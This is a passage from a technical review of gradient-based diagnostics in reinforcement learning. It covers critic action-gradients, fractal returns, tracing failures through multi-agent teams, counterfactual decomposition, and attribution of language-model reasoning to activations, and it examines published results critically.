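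D'Oro and Jaśkowski found it surprising that standard agents learn reasonable policies from such gradients. Averaging probably helps, because each update pools many states and ripples like the sine error largely cancel. New experience can also correct a mistake after the policy has exploited it. A diagnostic that uses the gradient at a single state benefits from neither the averaging nor the later correction.

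If training used the critic's action gradient, an error in that gradient may be why the agent learned a bad action. The learned gradient is then the right quantity for explaining how the policy came about, but not for predicting what a different action would achieve.

### When the true return has no usable slope

Even a perfect critic cannot give a useful derivative if the return has none. Suppose an object's distance from a centre point doubles at every step until it reaches 1 and then stays there. The cost of each step equals the current distance, and the discount factor is 0.9. An object at the centre stays there and incurs no cost. If it starts one millionth of a unit away, it reaches the limit after 20 steps, and the total cost is about 1.4. If it starts a million times closer, it reaches the limit after 40 steps, and the total cost is about 0.17, which is only eight times smaller. The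 ratio of cost to displacement therefore grows without bound as the displacement approaches zero, so V has no derivative at the centre.

The example is a special case of one in *Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization* (Wang, Herbert and Gao, 2023). The paper's theory compares two rates. Nearby trajectories in an unstable system separate roughly as $e^{\lambda t}$, where $\lambda$ is called the Lyapunov exponent, while discounting shrinks later rewards as $\gamma^t$. If $\lambda$ exceeds $-\log\gamma$, separation outpaces discounting, and the theory guarantees only that

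$$|V(s+\delta)-V(s)|\le C\,\lVert\delta\rVert^{\alpha},\qquad \alpha=\frac{-\log\gamma}{\lambda}<1 .$$

An exponent below 1 allows infinitely steep slopes. With $\gamma=0.99$, a separation that grows by just over 1% per step crosses the threshold. The paper proves a similar result for the return as a function of the policy's weights. These are worst-case guarantees, so the return can still be smooth. With a constant reward, for example, it is smooth no matter how chaotic the motion is.

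The researchers also developed a sample-based test. They add random noise to the policy's weights and measure the variance of the return at several noise levels. For a smooth return, halving the noise should divide the variance by about four, which gives a slope of 2 on a log-log plot. A randomly initialised policy for the inverted pendulum had a slope of 1.98. For the acrobot, a two-link pendulum with chaotic motion, they estimated an exponent $\alpha$ of about 0.43 with a discount factor of 0.9. On Hopper, the return along a line through weight space looked almost straight at a discount factor of 0.8 but jagged at 0.99.

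As the paper points out, the return is smooth if the episode is finite and the dynamics are differentiable, and its experiments summed rewards over only 1,000 steps. But the derivative can still be useless. If the separation between trajectories grows by 10% per step and $\gamma$ is 0.99, a displacement's discounted effect on step 1,000 has a derivative of around $10^{37}$. Because states are bounded, this slope can hold only for extremely small displacements.

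Randomness in the policy smooths the return by averaging it over many nearby trajectories. *Mollification Effects of Policy Gradient Methods* (2024) describes this smoothing as a filter that removes the finest detail. This may be why Ilyas and colleagues found a fairly smooth landscape on the humanoid task when they averaged over many episodes, whereas the fractal results come from deterministic policies. The smoothed return has a usable gradient, but the gradient's size depends on the amount of noise, so an analyst should compute it with the noise that the deployed agent will have.

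Backpropagation through a critic yields a finite number in all these cases, with no indication that the true slope is infinite or meaningless.

### Critics trained to match gradients

MAGE, the algorithm that D'Oro and Jaśkowski proposed, makes the slope part of the training target. If $\Delta=r+\gamma Q(s',\mu(s'))-Q(s,a)$ is the gap that a standard critic learns to reduce, MAGE minimises

$$\lVert\nabla_a\Delta\rVert+0.2\,|\Delta| .$$

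As in dual heuristic programming, the gradient has to pass through the environment. Since most environments are not differentiable, MAGE trains eight networks to predict the next state and differentiates them instead. The second term is necessary because training on the gradient alone got stuck in degenerate solutions, for reasons the researchers could not identify. On simulated control tasks, MAGE learned at least as fast as competing methods during the first 100,000 steps, but it took about twice as long to train as a similar method with a standard critic.

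MAGE moves part of the problem to the model of the environment. That model also learns from values, the observed next states, so its derivatives may be wrong for the same reasons as the critic's. If the recorded actions are a fixed function of the state, the model cannot separate their effects from the state's either. The Pendulum test used exact simulator derivatives in place of the learned model, so it doesn't show how accurate MAGE's slopes are when the model is imperfect. An older method, from *Compatible Value Gradients for Reinforcement Learning of Continuous Deep Policies* (2015), avoids the model. It trains a network to estimate the gradient from the effects of small random changes to the actions, which provide the variation needed to separate the actions' effects from the state's.

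Random environments create a further difficulty because the gradient of the return varies between episodes. *Distributional Value Gradients for Stochastic Environments* (Debes and Tuytelaars, 2026) trains a critic on the joint distribution of returns and their action gradients. In tests on six simulated robots, with ten random seeds each, the method performed about as well as the others when there was no added noise. When the researchers multiplied all observations in an episode by a random factor between 0.8 and 1.2, it beat every competitor on three of the six tasks, while MAGE's performance dropped sharply on Walker2d and Humanoid. These tests compared returns, so they are only indirect evidence that the gradients are accurate.

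Their theory guarantees that learning settles on a single solution if $\gamma\kappa<1$, where $\kappa$ grows with the sensitivity of the dynamics and the policy. As with the fractal returns, discounting must outweigh the growth of small differences. If $\kappa$ is 1.1, $\gamma$ must be below 0.91, which shortens the agent's effective horizon from 100 steps at $\gamma=0.99$ to about 11. The critic's gradient is then better behaved, but it reflects only the consequences over the next few steps.

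### Smoothing and agreement between critics

Smoothing reduces slope errors caused by ripples. If we average the critic's prediction over random actions with a standard deviation of 0.03, the largest slope error from the sine term falls from 1 to about 0.01. The same averaging doesn't correct the critic that learned $6.667\,a^2$, because that function is already smooth. Averaging only adds a small constant to the prediction and leaves the slope at −13.3, which has the wrong sign. The recordings contained nothing that could correct this error.

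Smoothing can also remove real features. Suppose the true cost jumps by 1 when the cart hits a wall. The slope at the jump is about 4 with a smoothing width of 0.1 and about 2 with a width of 0.2, so it depends on the width the analyst chooses.

Penalties during training have the same limitation. The critic that ignores the action has an action gradient of zero everywhere, so it incurs no penalty for changes in that gradient. The curvature penalty of Lee and colleagues discourages this solution, but it favours curvature whether or not the true Q has any. A smoother critic may still train a better policy, and its gradients will vary less from one state to the next, but neither benefit requires those gradients to match the gradients of the true return.

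Another check is to fit several critics with different initial weights and different subsets of the episodes, then compare their gradients. If the gradients differ in sign, that is a good reason to discard the result. Agreement is weaker evidence, because the critics may share an error. For example, networks that initially depend little on the action could all learn to ignore it, and they would then agree on a slope near zero. TD3's two critics are even less independent, because both learn from the same targets.

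### Checking slopes with rollouts

A simulator that can return to a saved state allows a direct test. The analyst restores the state, changes the action by $+h$, lets the policy choose all later actions, and records the return. After a second run with a change of $-h$, the estimated slope is

$$\frac{G(s,a+h)-G(s,a-h)}{2h},$$

where $G$ is the return, or the total cost in the cart example. For the half-trained cart at $s=2$ with $h=0.1$, the costs are 6.827 and 6.560. The estimate is 1.333, which immediately rules out the two false critics. If the agent has a memory, the analyst must restore that too.

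In a random environment, the number of runs needed depends strongly on $h$. If the total cost varies between runs with a standard deviation of 1, estimating the slope to within about 0.1 takes 5,000 runs on each side for $h=0.1$, but only 200 for $h=0.5$. Using the same random numbers on both sides can greatly reduce the number of runs, as long as the two trajectories stay close together. A larger step approximates the local slope less closely, but if the agent's motors are typically off by 0.5, the engineer needs to know the effect of a change of that size anyway.

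Repeating the test with several step sizes also reveals returns that are not smooth. For a smooth return, the estimates converge as $h$ shrinks. With an exponent of 0.43, they can grow by a factor of almost four each time $h$ becomes ten times smaller, so the slope has no single value.

Rollouts are too slow to replace the critic at every step, but an analyst can use them to test a random sample of states, plus the states on which a diagnosis depends, and report how often the critic's gradient has the right sign and roughly the right size. When there are many motors, changing them all at once in a random direction tests the gradient along that direction with a single pair of runs. The simulator also has errors, so a critic that passes these tests may still be wrong about the physical machine.

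## Tracing a failure through a team of agents

When one agent in a team fails, a healthy teammate may be the first to behave abnormally. If two robots are carrying a beam and one slows down, its partner may lurch and lose its balance while the slow robot still moves smoothly. A monitor watching both would then identify the wrong robot as the source. Shefin and colleagues call such cases "downstream-first". Teams of language-model agents have the same problem. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that the step that exposes a failure may lie downstream of the error that caused it.

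The method of Shefin and colleagues has two stages. The alarm stage finds the first agent whose policy becomes fragile. The traceback stage uses derivatives of the critics to work back to the failure source, which is the agent whose deviation started the failure. The method assumes that each episode has only one source.

### The first alarm

The alarm stage applies Korkmaz and Brown-Cohen's fragility test to each agent separately. The first agent whose Taylor remainder leaves its own baseline range becomes the initial candidate.

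The test needs only the agent's own policy and observation, but it can still respond to trouble elsewhere in the team because the observation usually includes teammates' positions or the effects of their actions. If a teammate moves oddly, the observation changes, and the policy may enter a region where its cost function is sharply curved.

This also helps to explain why the wrong agent can raise the first alarm. The researchers simulate a failure by replacing an agent's action with a harmful one. This does not alter the agent's policy, and the commitment cost depends only on the policy and the observation. The source's remainder is therefore not affected until the bad action changes what the source observes, and by then its teammates' observations may have changed too. The first alarm then comes from the policy most sensitive to the change.

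### Derivatives with respect to a teammate's action

For each agent, the traceback needs a critic $Q_i(s,a_1,\dots,a_n)$ that takes the state and every agent's action as input. MADDPG, an extension of DDPG to teams, trains such critics, although each policy takes only its own agent's observation as input. HATRPO, a team algorithm that limits how far each update can change a policy, learns only V, so Shefin and colleagues use a probe critic. They train it on either the observed returns or the reward plus its own estimate for the next step.

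The method treats $L_i=-Q_i$ as agent $i$'s cost. For a teammate $j$, it computes

$$g_{ij}=\frac{\partial L_i}{\partial a_j},\qquad H_{ij}=\frac{\partial^2 L_i}{\partial a_j^2},\qquad G_{ij}=\lVert g_{ij}\rVert,\qquad D_{ij}=g_{ij}^{\top}H_{ij}\,g_{ij}.$$

$G_{ij}$ measures how strongly a small change in the teammate's action affects agent $i$'s predicted return. $D_{ij}$ equals $G_{ij}^2$ times the curvature of the cost along the direction of change in the teammate's action that raises the cost fastest. When $D_{ij}$ is positive, the cost rises increasingly fast in that direction, and the paper calls the influence accelerating. When it is negative, the slope flattens out. A program can compute $D_{ij}$ without building the full matrix $H_{ij}$, but it has to repeat the calculation for every ordered pair of agents, which means 20 times for a team of five.

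Suppose the slope is 2 and the teammate's action deviates by 0.5 in the harmful direction. A straight line predicts an added harm of 1. A curvature of 4 raises that to 1.5, and a curvature of −4 lowers it to 0.5.

However, the sign of the curvature doesn't measure the size of the harm. The same deviation adds 4.875 when the slope is 10 and the curvature is −1, but only 0.175 when the slope is 0.1 and the curvature is 1. Because the traceback uses only the sign of $D_{ij}$, it would ignore the step with the steep slope and count the one with the shallow slope.

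### Walking back from the alarm

For the agent $i$ under examination, the traceback gives each teammate $j$ the score

$$I_{j\to i}=\sum_{t=t^*-K}^{t^*}\omega(t^*-t)\;\mathbb 1\{D_{ij}^t>0\}\;\bigl|R_j^t-\bar R_j\bigr| .$$

Here $t^*$ is the time of the first alarm, $K$ sets the length of the window, and $\omega$ is a weight that favours recent steps. $R_j^t$ is the teammate's own Taylor remainder, and $\bar R_j$ is its baseline mean. The critic determines only which steps count, and each of those steps adds the teammate's own deviation from its baseline.

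The loop starts at the agent that raised the alarm and scores all its teammates. It moves to the teammate with the highest score and repeats the calculation from there, over the same window. It stops when the highest score is negligible or belongs to an agent already in the chain. The last agent added to the chain is the estimated failure source.

In a made-up example with three agents, A raises the alarm and the loop scores B and C.

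| | Two steps before the alarm | One step before | At the alarm | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | |
| B's deviation | 4 | 6 | 8, ignored because $D$ is negative | 4 |
| C's deviation | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3.5 |

The loop moves from A to B and then scores A and C as possible influences on B. Because A raised the alarm, its deviations are large, say 1, 3 and 12. If $D$ is positive at all three steps, A scores 13.75, more than C can reach. A is already in the chain, so the loop stops and names B. If C had disturbed B, the loop would miss C. This is likely to be common, since the agent that raised the alarm usually has a large deviation inside the window.

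The printed algorithm also never compares a teammate's score with the original candidate's. It keeps the alarm stage's answer only if every teammate's score is negligible, and the analyst must decide what counts as negligible. A lower cut-off would overturn more of the alarm stage's mistakes, but also more of its correct answers.

### The contagion graph

The method then builds a "contagion graph". Each failing agent is a node, and an arrow from $j$ to $k$ means that $j$'s actions may have destabilised $k$. Each node's label gives the agent's instability occupancy, which is the number of steps for which its policy was unstable, counted from the first time the remainder left its normal range to the last.

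Each arrow has two scores. The influence score is the average of $G_{kj}$ over a window of steps. The critical rate is the percentage of those steps on which $D_{kj}$ is positive and $G_{kj}$ reaches a threshold, such as its median over the episode. For example, if $G_{kj}$ takes the values 1, 1, 2, 4 and 2, the influence score is 2. If the threshold is 2 and $D_{kj}$ is positive at only the last two steps, the critical rate is 40%.

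To decide which arrows to draw, the method ranks the candidates by

$$S_{j\to k}=\sum_t\omega(t_k-t)\,\max(D_{kj}^t,0)\,G_{kj}^t ,$$

where $t_k$ is the time of agent $k$'s alarm. It keeps an arrow if its score is at least a set fraction, for example half, of the highest score among $k$'s candidates. Since $D$ already contains the square of the slope, each term grows with the cube of the slope. Doubling the slope at the same curvature multiplies the term by eight, so a single sensitive moment can decide which arrows appear. This ranking also uses different weights from the traceback, so the strongest arrow into an agent need not come from the teammate that the traceback selects.

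As formally defined, the window runs from $j$'s alarm to $k$'s alarm. It would therefore exclude a failure source that raised its alarm after its victim did, which is the case the graph is meant to explain. The published graphs avoid this by using a window of up to five steps that ends at the victim's alarm.

### A case in which the wrong agent raises the alarm

Shefin and colleagues illustrate the traceback with Simple Spread, a simulated task in which agents move on a plane to cover landmarks. In one episode with five MADDPG agents, they perturbed agent 3 from step 5 to step 8. Agent 1 raised the first alarm at step 7. The remainders of agents 0 and 2 rose but stayed below their thresholds, while agent 3's remainder changed comparatively little during the perturbation. Agent 1 also had the most sustained instability, so from its graph alone it would have looked like the source of the failure.

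Just before the alarm, the critic's derivatives indicated that agents 3, 2 and 0 were influencing agent 1. The traceback then correctly identified agent 3 as the source of the failure.

It is less clear why agent 3 ranked above agents 0 and 2. The published score adds up each teammate's own deviation, and agent 3's was small. The sign of $D$ may have caused the score to include more steps, or later ones, for agent 3 than for agents 0 and 2. The paper's account of this case also mentions weighting by the critic's slope, which would give an agent with a small deviation a better chance of ranking high. The five-step window before the alarm covers steps 3 to 7, so it includes two steps from before the perturbation began.

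In a downstream-first failure, one would expect the source to show little visible instability, and the published traceback score is least suited to finding such a source.

### How often the method finds the source

The researchers tested teams on 500 base episodes of Simple Spread with three agents, 500 with five agents, and 100 of 3s_vs_3z, a StarCraft scenario in which three units fight three opponents. They trained teams with both MADDPG and HATRPO. The correction rate in the table covers only downstream-first cases.

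| Task | Algorithm | Correct first alarm | Correction rate | Correct after traceback | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple Spread, 3 agents | MADDPG | 95.7% | 66.9% | 98.6% | 2.9 |
| Simple Spread, 3 agents | HATRPO | 99.1% | 66.7% | 99.4% | 0.3 |
| Simple Spread, 5 agents | MADDPG | 88.1% | 40.1% | 92.8% | 4.7 |
| Simple Spread, 5 agents | HATRPO | 98.9% | 48.6% | 99.2% | 0.3 |
| StarCraft | MADDPG | 84.0% | 70.8% | 88.2% | 4.2 |
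| StarCraft | HATRPO | 94.8% | 67.7% | 98.3% | 3.5 |

The combined accuracy of 88.2–99.4% is far above random guessing, which would be right a third of the time with three agents and a fifth with five. Most of that accuracy comes from the alarm stage. The paper's text differs from its table in two places. The text gives correction rates of up to 76.9%, but the highest in the table is 70.8%. The text also gives gains of 4.7 to 8.2 points for MADDPG, but the table gives 2.9, 4.7 and 4.2.

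The 88.2% accuracy reported for MADDPG on StarCraft is puzzlingly low. The alarm stage was wrong in 16% of cases. If all of these errors were downstream-first, correcting 70.8% of them would add 11.3 points and bring the accuracy to 95.3%. Many of the errors may have been of another kind, such as episodes with no alarm at all, or the traceback may have overturned correct answers. The published results don't show which.

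The same arithmetic reproduces the combined accuracy to within about 0.1 points in three of the other settings: both MADDPG teams in Simple Spread and the HATRPO team in StarCraft. In those settings, the traceback apparently turned almost no correct alarms into wrong ones. That would be impressive if the researchers ran it on every episode. If they ran it only where they knew the alarm was wrong, the combined figure would overstate what an operator could achieve, since an operator does not know which alarms are wrong. The paper defines a separate measure, the share of chains that end at the true source, which would help settle which they did, but the table does not include it.

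Shefin and colleagues attribute HATRPO's more accurate first alarms to smoother gradients. They also expected the traceback to work better where agents depend closely on one another, as in combat, than in Simple Spread. The five-agent results fit this expectation, but the three-agent correction rates are almost as high as those for StarCraft. HATRPO's probe critics corrected about the same share of mistakes as MADDPG's trained critics. But HATRPO's first alarm was wrong only about 1% of the time in Simple Spread, so its correction rates there come from relatively few cases.

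The researchers did not compare their source-finding accuracy with a baseline. They explain that earlier anomaly detectors address a different problem, since they mark unusual behaviour without identifying the first agent to fail. But a detector that scores each agent could serve as a baseline, with the first agent whose score becomes abnormal taken as the source.

Since the researchers replace an agent's action in these experiments, an analyst who has the policies could use an even simpler baseline and compare each executed action with the one the agent's policy would have chosen. The first mismatch identifies the source if the policies are deterministic, and a very unlikely action would be strong evidence if they are probabilistic. This check would fail if a sensor broke, because the policy would then respond as trained to a false reading. Comparing the two methods on sensor faults would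 therefore show more clearly what the gradient method adds.

Results for one kind of fault may not carry over to another. *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that policies that tolerate noise in every agent's actions may still fail when a single agent's observations are noisy.

### Paired interventions

A separate experiment tested whether the critic's derivatives identify moments when one agent can disrupt another. For each ordered pair of agents, the researchers chose "critical" steps, where $G$ was high and $D$ was positive, and "robust" steps, where $G$ was low and $D$ was zero or negative. They replaced the influencing agent's action with a harmful one, equally strong at both kinds of step, and compared what followed. The experiment included 6,000 runs of three-agent Simple Spread, 20,000 of the five-agent version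 and 1,200 of StarCraft.

The table shows how often the intervention at a critical step had the more severe effect, by three measures. Chance is 50%.

| Algorithm | Task | Duration of instability | Loss of reward | Loss of Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MADDPG | Simple Spread, 3 agents | 77.7% | 48.4% | 51.2% |
| MADDPG | Simple Spread, 5 agents | 71.3% | 51.2% | 49.9% |
| MADDPG | StarCraft | 54.5% | 47.7% | 53.2% |
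| HATRPO | Simple Spread, 3 agents | 74.0% | 62.3% | 59.6% |
| HATRPO | Simple Spread, 5 agents | 82.4% | 56.6% | 72.1% |
| HATRPO | StarCraft | 59.7% | 52.7% | 45.7% |

In Simple Spread, critical steps clearly led to longer instability. The StarCraft result for MADDPG, 54.5%, is much weaker. Its 1,200 runs form 600 pairs, which would give a standard error of about two percentage points if the pairs were independent. But the pairs come from only 100 base episodes, so the real uncertainty is probably larger, and the result may be little more than chance.

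Shefin and colleagues conclude that the duration of instability reveals vulnerabilities that reward and Q do not, but the longer instability may often not have mattered for the task. With MADDPG, critical steps led to the larger loss of reward about half the time in every setting. $G$ also barely predicted which intervention would reduce Q more, which is a problem for the method because $G$ is supposed to measure how much a teammate's action affects an agent's predicted return.

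The comparison also changes $G$ and $D$ together, so it cannot show whether the sign of the curvature adds information beyond the size of the slope. Testing that would require comparing steps with similar slopes and opposite curvatures. The groups of steps may also have come disproportionately from different parts of an episode, for example one from moments when agents were moving quickly and the other from moments when they had already reached their landmarks.

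### Positive curvature without coupling

A further objection, which the paper does not discuss, follows from applying the calculus of the cart example to a team. Suppose two agents push the same cart by $a$ and $b$, so that its position changes from $s$ to $s+a+b$. Each step costs $s^2+a^2+b^2$, and both agents share this cost. The lowest achievable total cost is $1.366\,s^2$, so

$$Q(s,a,b)=s^2+a^2+b^2+1.366\,(s+a+b)^2 .$$

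At $s=2$, the cost is lowest when both agents take the action −0.732, so the derivative of each agent's cost with respect to its own action is zero there. Because both agents have the same Q, the derivative with respect to the teammate's action is also zero, and so are $G$ and $D$. The diagnostic would show no influence between the agents, even though they push the same cart.

If the teammate then makes an error, $D$ becomes positive, because the curvature with respect to its action is 4.732. The same happens near any interior optimum where the cost curves upwards in every direction. The test $D>0$ would therefore admit every teammate that is slightly off its best action, even if its error cannot affect the agent being examined.

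The mixed derivative $\partial^2Q/\partial a\,\partial b$ measures the coupling and is 2.732 here. Dividing it by the curvature with respect to $a$ and changing the sign gives −0.577, so if the teammate's action is off by one unit, the agent's best action shifts by 0.577 units in the opposite direction. The traceback does not use the mixed derivative.

Suppose instead that each agent has its own cart, but the two still share the total cost. The mixed derivative is then zero and one agent's error cannot disturb the other, yet the test would still pass.

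| An agent fails to move when its cart is at $s=2$ | $D$ in its teammate's critic | Mixed derivative |
|---|---|---|
| Both agents push the same cart | 57 | 2.73 |
| Each agent pushes its own cart | 219 | 0 |

$D$ is larger for the agents that cannot affect each other. It measures how badly the error hurts the shared return, not whether it destabilises a teammate. A more direct measure of that effect would multiply two sensitivities: how much the failing agent's action changes the teammate's next observation, and how much that observation changes the teammate's action. The product is −0.366 for the shared cart and zero for separate carts. Computing it requires a model of the environment or a simulator for testing small changes.

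Trained agents do tend towards shared values, as the objection assumes. Gross, Betten and Spieker (2026) argue in *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that agents trained on a shared reward should assign about the same value to the same situation. They use this to diagnose failures that involve no perturbation. They add up the differences between the agents' highest Q-values at the start of an episode and run the test only if the total exceeds a threshold.

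In one task, an agent that cannot move tells another which landmark to reach. When the agents trained separately, a search guided by this filter found 1,008 failures in 4,444 episodes, compared with 1,250 in 25,000 randomly chosen episodes. The search also used a genetic algorithm, so the difference is not due to the filter alone. The disagreement indicates that the team may fail, but it does not identify the agent at fault.

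Several features of the experiments by Shefin and colleagues weaken the objection. A strong perturbation moves the team far from its optimum, to a region where the slope is not zero and the curvature may have either sign. Discrete actions have no interior optimum, and when the method replaces them with a continuous mixture, the best choice usually lies at a corner of the permitted range, where the slope need not be zero. In Simple Spread, as Gross and colleagues explain, agents share a reward for covering landmarks but also receive individual penalties for collisions, so their critics can disagree. Shefin and colleagues also found steps where $D$ was zero or negative for the paired interventions, so the test does rule out some steps.

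However, those negative values may partly reflect errors in the critics' curvature. The choice of network also affects $D$. A ReLU critic is linear in the actions almost everywhere, so its $D$ would normally be zero and the traceback would find no accelerating steps. If a softmax produces the continuous mixture and the analyst differentiates with respect to the softmax's inputs, the softmax adds curvature unrelated to how the team interacts.

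Shefin and colleagues acknowledge that their method relies on a differentiable critic whose gradients roughly match the agents' actual influence on one another. They also say that it assumes a single source, is sensitive to thresholds and window lengths, and needs extra computation for first and second derivatives.

### Separating effects through agents from effects through the environment

Changing an agent's action can alter an outcome directly through the environment or indirectly by changing what the agents do later. In *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024) separate these effects without using gradients. They take a recorded episode, infer the random influences that could have produced it, and ask what would have happened under the same influences if one agent had acted differently.

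Their main example is a simulated patient with sepsis. In each round, an AI system recommends a treatment and a clinician may override it. In one failed episode, they estimate that overriding the AI at step 10 would have had an 82% chance of saving the patient. About 45.6% of that effect would have come from changes in what the clinician and the AI did afterwards, and the rest from changes in the patient's condition.

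The split is not a simple sum of two separate effects, because later decisions and the patient's condition interact. Suppose a changed treatment would raise the chance of survival by 0.1 if all later decisions stayed the same. Changing only the later decisions would also raise it by 0.1, but both changes together would raise it by 0.5. Adding the separate effects gives only 0.2. Triantafyllou and colleagues instead use

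$$\text{total effect}=\text{effect through agents}-\text{reverse effect through states}.$$

The reverse effect is how much the outcome changes when the state changes are removed from the changed episode but the agents' new decisions are kept. In the example it is 0.1 − 0.5 = −0.4, so the total effect is 0.1 − (−0.4) = 0.5. This formula always gives the exact total, but it attributes the whole interaction to the state.

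The method uses the Shapley value to divide the effect through agents among the individual agents. This value averages each agent's added contribution over all the orders in which the agents could be added to the calculation. The researchers tested the method on 8,728 alternative actions from failed treatments, each of which would have raised the chance of success by at least 80 percentage points. The sum of the clinician's and the AI's separate effects differed from their joint effect by up to 95%, while the Shapley shares always added up to it. As the simulated clinician's trust in the AI rose, the clinician's share fell, reaching zero when the clinician never overrode a recommendation.

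An agent can play a part in an effect even if its share is small. In another experiment, a language model gave instructions to two robots. When the researchers made one robot pick up a different object, the language model changed its delivery instruction, but its share of the effect was zero. The language model could not act on the environment directly, so the calculation assigned all of the effect that passed through agents to the robot that carried out the instruction.

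For a downstream-first failure, an analyst could use this approach to test the traceback's conclusion by restoring the suspected source's normal action and estimating how much of the failure would disappear, and by what route. The estimate depends on causal assumptions that recordings can't confirm, because different models can fit the same recorded behaviour but predict different outcomes for the restored action. The amount of computation also grows with the number of agents and the length of the episode. An exact Shapley calculation considers every subset of agents, so there are 4 subsets for two agents and 1,024 for ten.

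### Using sensitivities to share out a team's cost

Sensitivities can also guide training by identifying which agents should change their behaviour after a collective mistake. *SafeDiSTL* (Zheng, Singh and Mangharam, 2026) considers three robots pushing a package around obstacles. If the package hits an obstacle, penalising all three robots equally may discourage the two that were pushing correctly and leave the team stuck.

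Their method measures the worst safety violation in an episode and differentiates a smooth version of it with respect to every action. If $z_{i,t}$ is the size of the derivative for agent $i$ at step $t$, then the agent's share of any new cost $\Delta c_t$ is

$$\tilde c_{i,t}=N\,\Delta c_t\,\frac{z_{i,t}}{\sum_j z_{j,t}},$$

where $N$ is the number of agents. With sensitivities of 3, 1 and 0 and a new cost of 0.2, the three robots receive 0.45, 0.15 and 0. The average is still 0.2, so the method changes who bears the cost but not the team's average.

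This sensitivity comes from differentiating the simulated physics over the whole recorded episode, rather than from differentiating a critic. It includes delayed physical effects but holds all the other recorded actions fixed, so it leaves out how one agent's mistake changes its teammates' later decisions. A team critic's estimate of expected return includes the effect of those decisions, but only as accurately as the critic has learned it.

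In the package task with one obstacle, teams trained with the sensitivity-based shares reached the goal without a collision in 35.6% of episodes, compared with at most 5.6% for four versions with equal shares. In a navigation task where agents had to stay within communication range, the figures were 43.9% and at most 12.0%.

The advantage did not extend to traffic control, where agents had to keep a central area from becoming overloaded. One version with equal shares completed 78.6% as many trips as an unconstrained team, compared with 71.4% for sensitivity-based shares. Both cut the time spent above the area's limit to at most 0.5% of the unconstrained team's.

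These experiments test whether the shares improve training, not whether the agent with the largest share caused an accident. The sensitivity discards the sign of the derivative, so a robot that pushes the package towards an obstacle can receive the same share as one that pushes equally hard away from it. Zheng and colleagues suggest including the direction of influence in future work. They also caution that the method needs differentiable physics or many extra simulations, and that dividing the cost among agents may bias the policy gradient even though the total stays the same.

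## Sensitivity of return to a network's weights, activations and training data

Once an engineer knows which agent failed, the next step is to find what in that agent or its training caused the failure. The expected return depends on the network's hidden activations, its weights and the experience it learned from, and researchers have developed sensitivity measures for all three.

### Differentiating the return with respect to an activation

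In many tasks the return has no useful derivative. For example, a language model's answer to a maths problem is either right or wrong. But the probabilities of the model's actions do have derivatives, which are enough to estimate the gradient of the expected return.

Let $h$ be a hidden activation, $P(\tau;h)$ the probability of an episode $\tau$ given that activation, and $R(\tau)$ the episode's return. The expected return is $J(h)=\sum_\tau P(\tau;h)R(\tau)$, so

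$$\frac{dJ}{dh}=\sum_\tau R(\tau)\,\frac{dP(\tau;h)}{dh}=\mathbb E_\tau\!\left[R(\tau)\,\frac{d\log P(\tau;h)}{dh}\right]=\mathbb E_\tau\!\left[R(\tau)\sum_t\frac{\partial\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t;h)}{\partial h}\right].$$

The second step uses the log-derivative identity, $dP/dh=P\cdot d\log P/dh$. The third step holds because $P$ is a product of the policy's action probabilities and the environment's transition probabilities, and only the action probabilities depend on $h$. This is the formula used to train probabilistic policies, except that the derivative is taken with respect to an activation instead of the weights.

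Suppose a model gives the right answer with probability $p=1/(1+e^{-2h})$ and earns a reward of 1 for it and 0 otherwise. At $h=0$, both the probability and its slope with respect to $h$ are 0.5. The policy-gradient estimate multiplies the reward by the slope of the sampled answer's log-probability, which is 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. A right answer therefore contributes 1 and a wrong one 0, so the average is correct but individual samples are noisy. Subtracting the expected reward of 0.5 gives an advantage of 0.5 for a right answer and −0.5 for a wrong one. The contributions become 0.5 × 1 and −0.5 × −1, so every sample gives exactly 0.5. In real models, this subtraction reduces the noise but doesn't eliminate it.

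### Finding the components behind a model's reasoning

*From Outcome to Representation* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies the formula to language models that solve problems step by step. The text so far is the state, the next token (a word or part of a word) is the action, and a complete answer is an episode. The paper's method, Integrated Policy Gradient, applies integrated gradients to activations instead of inputs, along a path that starts at zero activation.

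The model writes a group of three or five answers to each question. The reward comes from either a rule that checks the final answer or a separate reward model that scores it. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. The program uses these advantages to weight the derivatives of the log-probabilities at ten points along the path, averages each component's score over the questions, and ranks the components. A component is either a neuron or a feature from a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that rewrites the activations as a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at once.

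The best evidence comes from setting the top-ranked features to zero, which lowered accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems, from 63.0% to 28.8%. Removing random features lowered it only to 59.8%. Removing the top-ranked features also lowered the score on a test of general instruction-following from 12.1 to 10.8, but this was a smaller drop than random removal caused, so the damage was largely specific to reasoning.

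The researchers also amplified the components. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for Qwen2.5-Math, a small maths model, and Llama 3.1, a larger general-purpose one. AIME is a mathematics competition and GPQA consists of graduate-level science questions.

| Model and test | Original | Random components | Selected neurons | Selected features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, MATH-500 | 63.0 | 63.2 | 65.8 | 66.0 |
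| Qwen, AIME | 10.0 | 16.7 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| Qwen, GPQA | 24.8 | 26.8 | 33.3 | 35.4 |
| Llama, MATH-500 | 41.8 | 41.4 | 42.4 | 44.0 |
| Llama, AIME | 6.7 | 6.7 | 13.3 | 20.0 |
| Llama, GPQA | 23.2 | 27.8 | 27.3 | 29.8 |

AIME has only 30 problems, so Qwen's improvement from 10% to 20% means three more correct answers, compared with two more from amplifying random components. On GPQA, amplifying random components helped Llama slightly more than amplifying the selected neurons did. Qwen's large gain on GPQA also depended on the reward model. When the reward was whether the answer was correct, accuracy reached only 26.8%, the same as with random components.

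Averaging along the path added little. Without it, the selected neurons raised Qwen's MATH-500 score to 64.6%, with six fewer problems solved than with averaging. One reason may be that the formula, as printed, reuses the same answers at every point on the path, although a model with a weaker activation would generate different ones.

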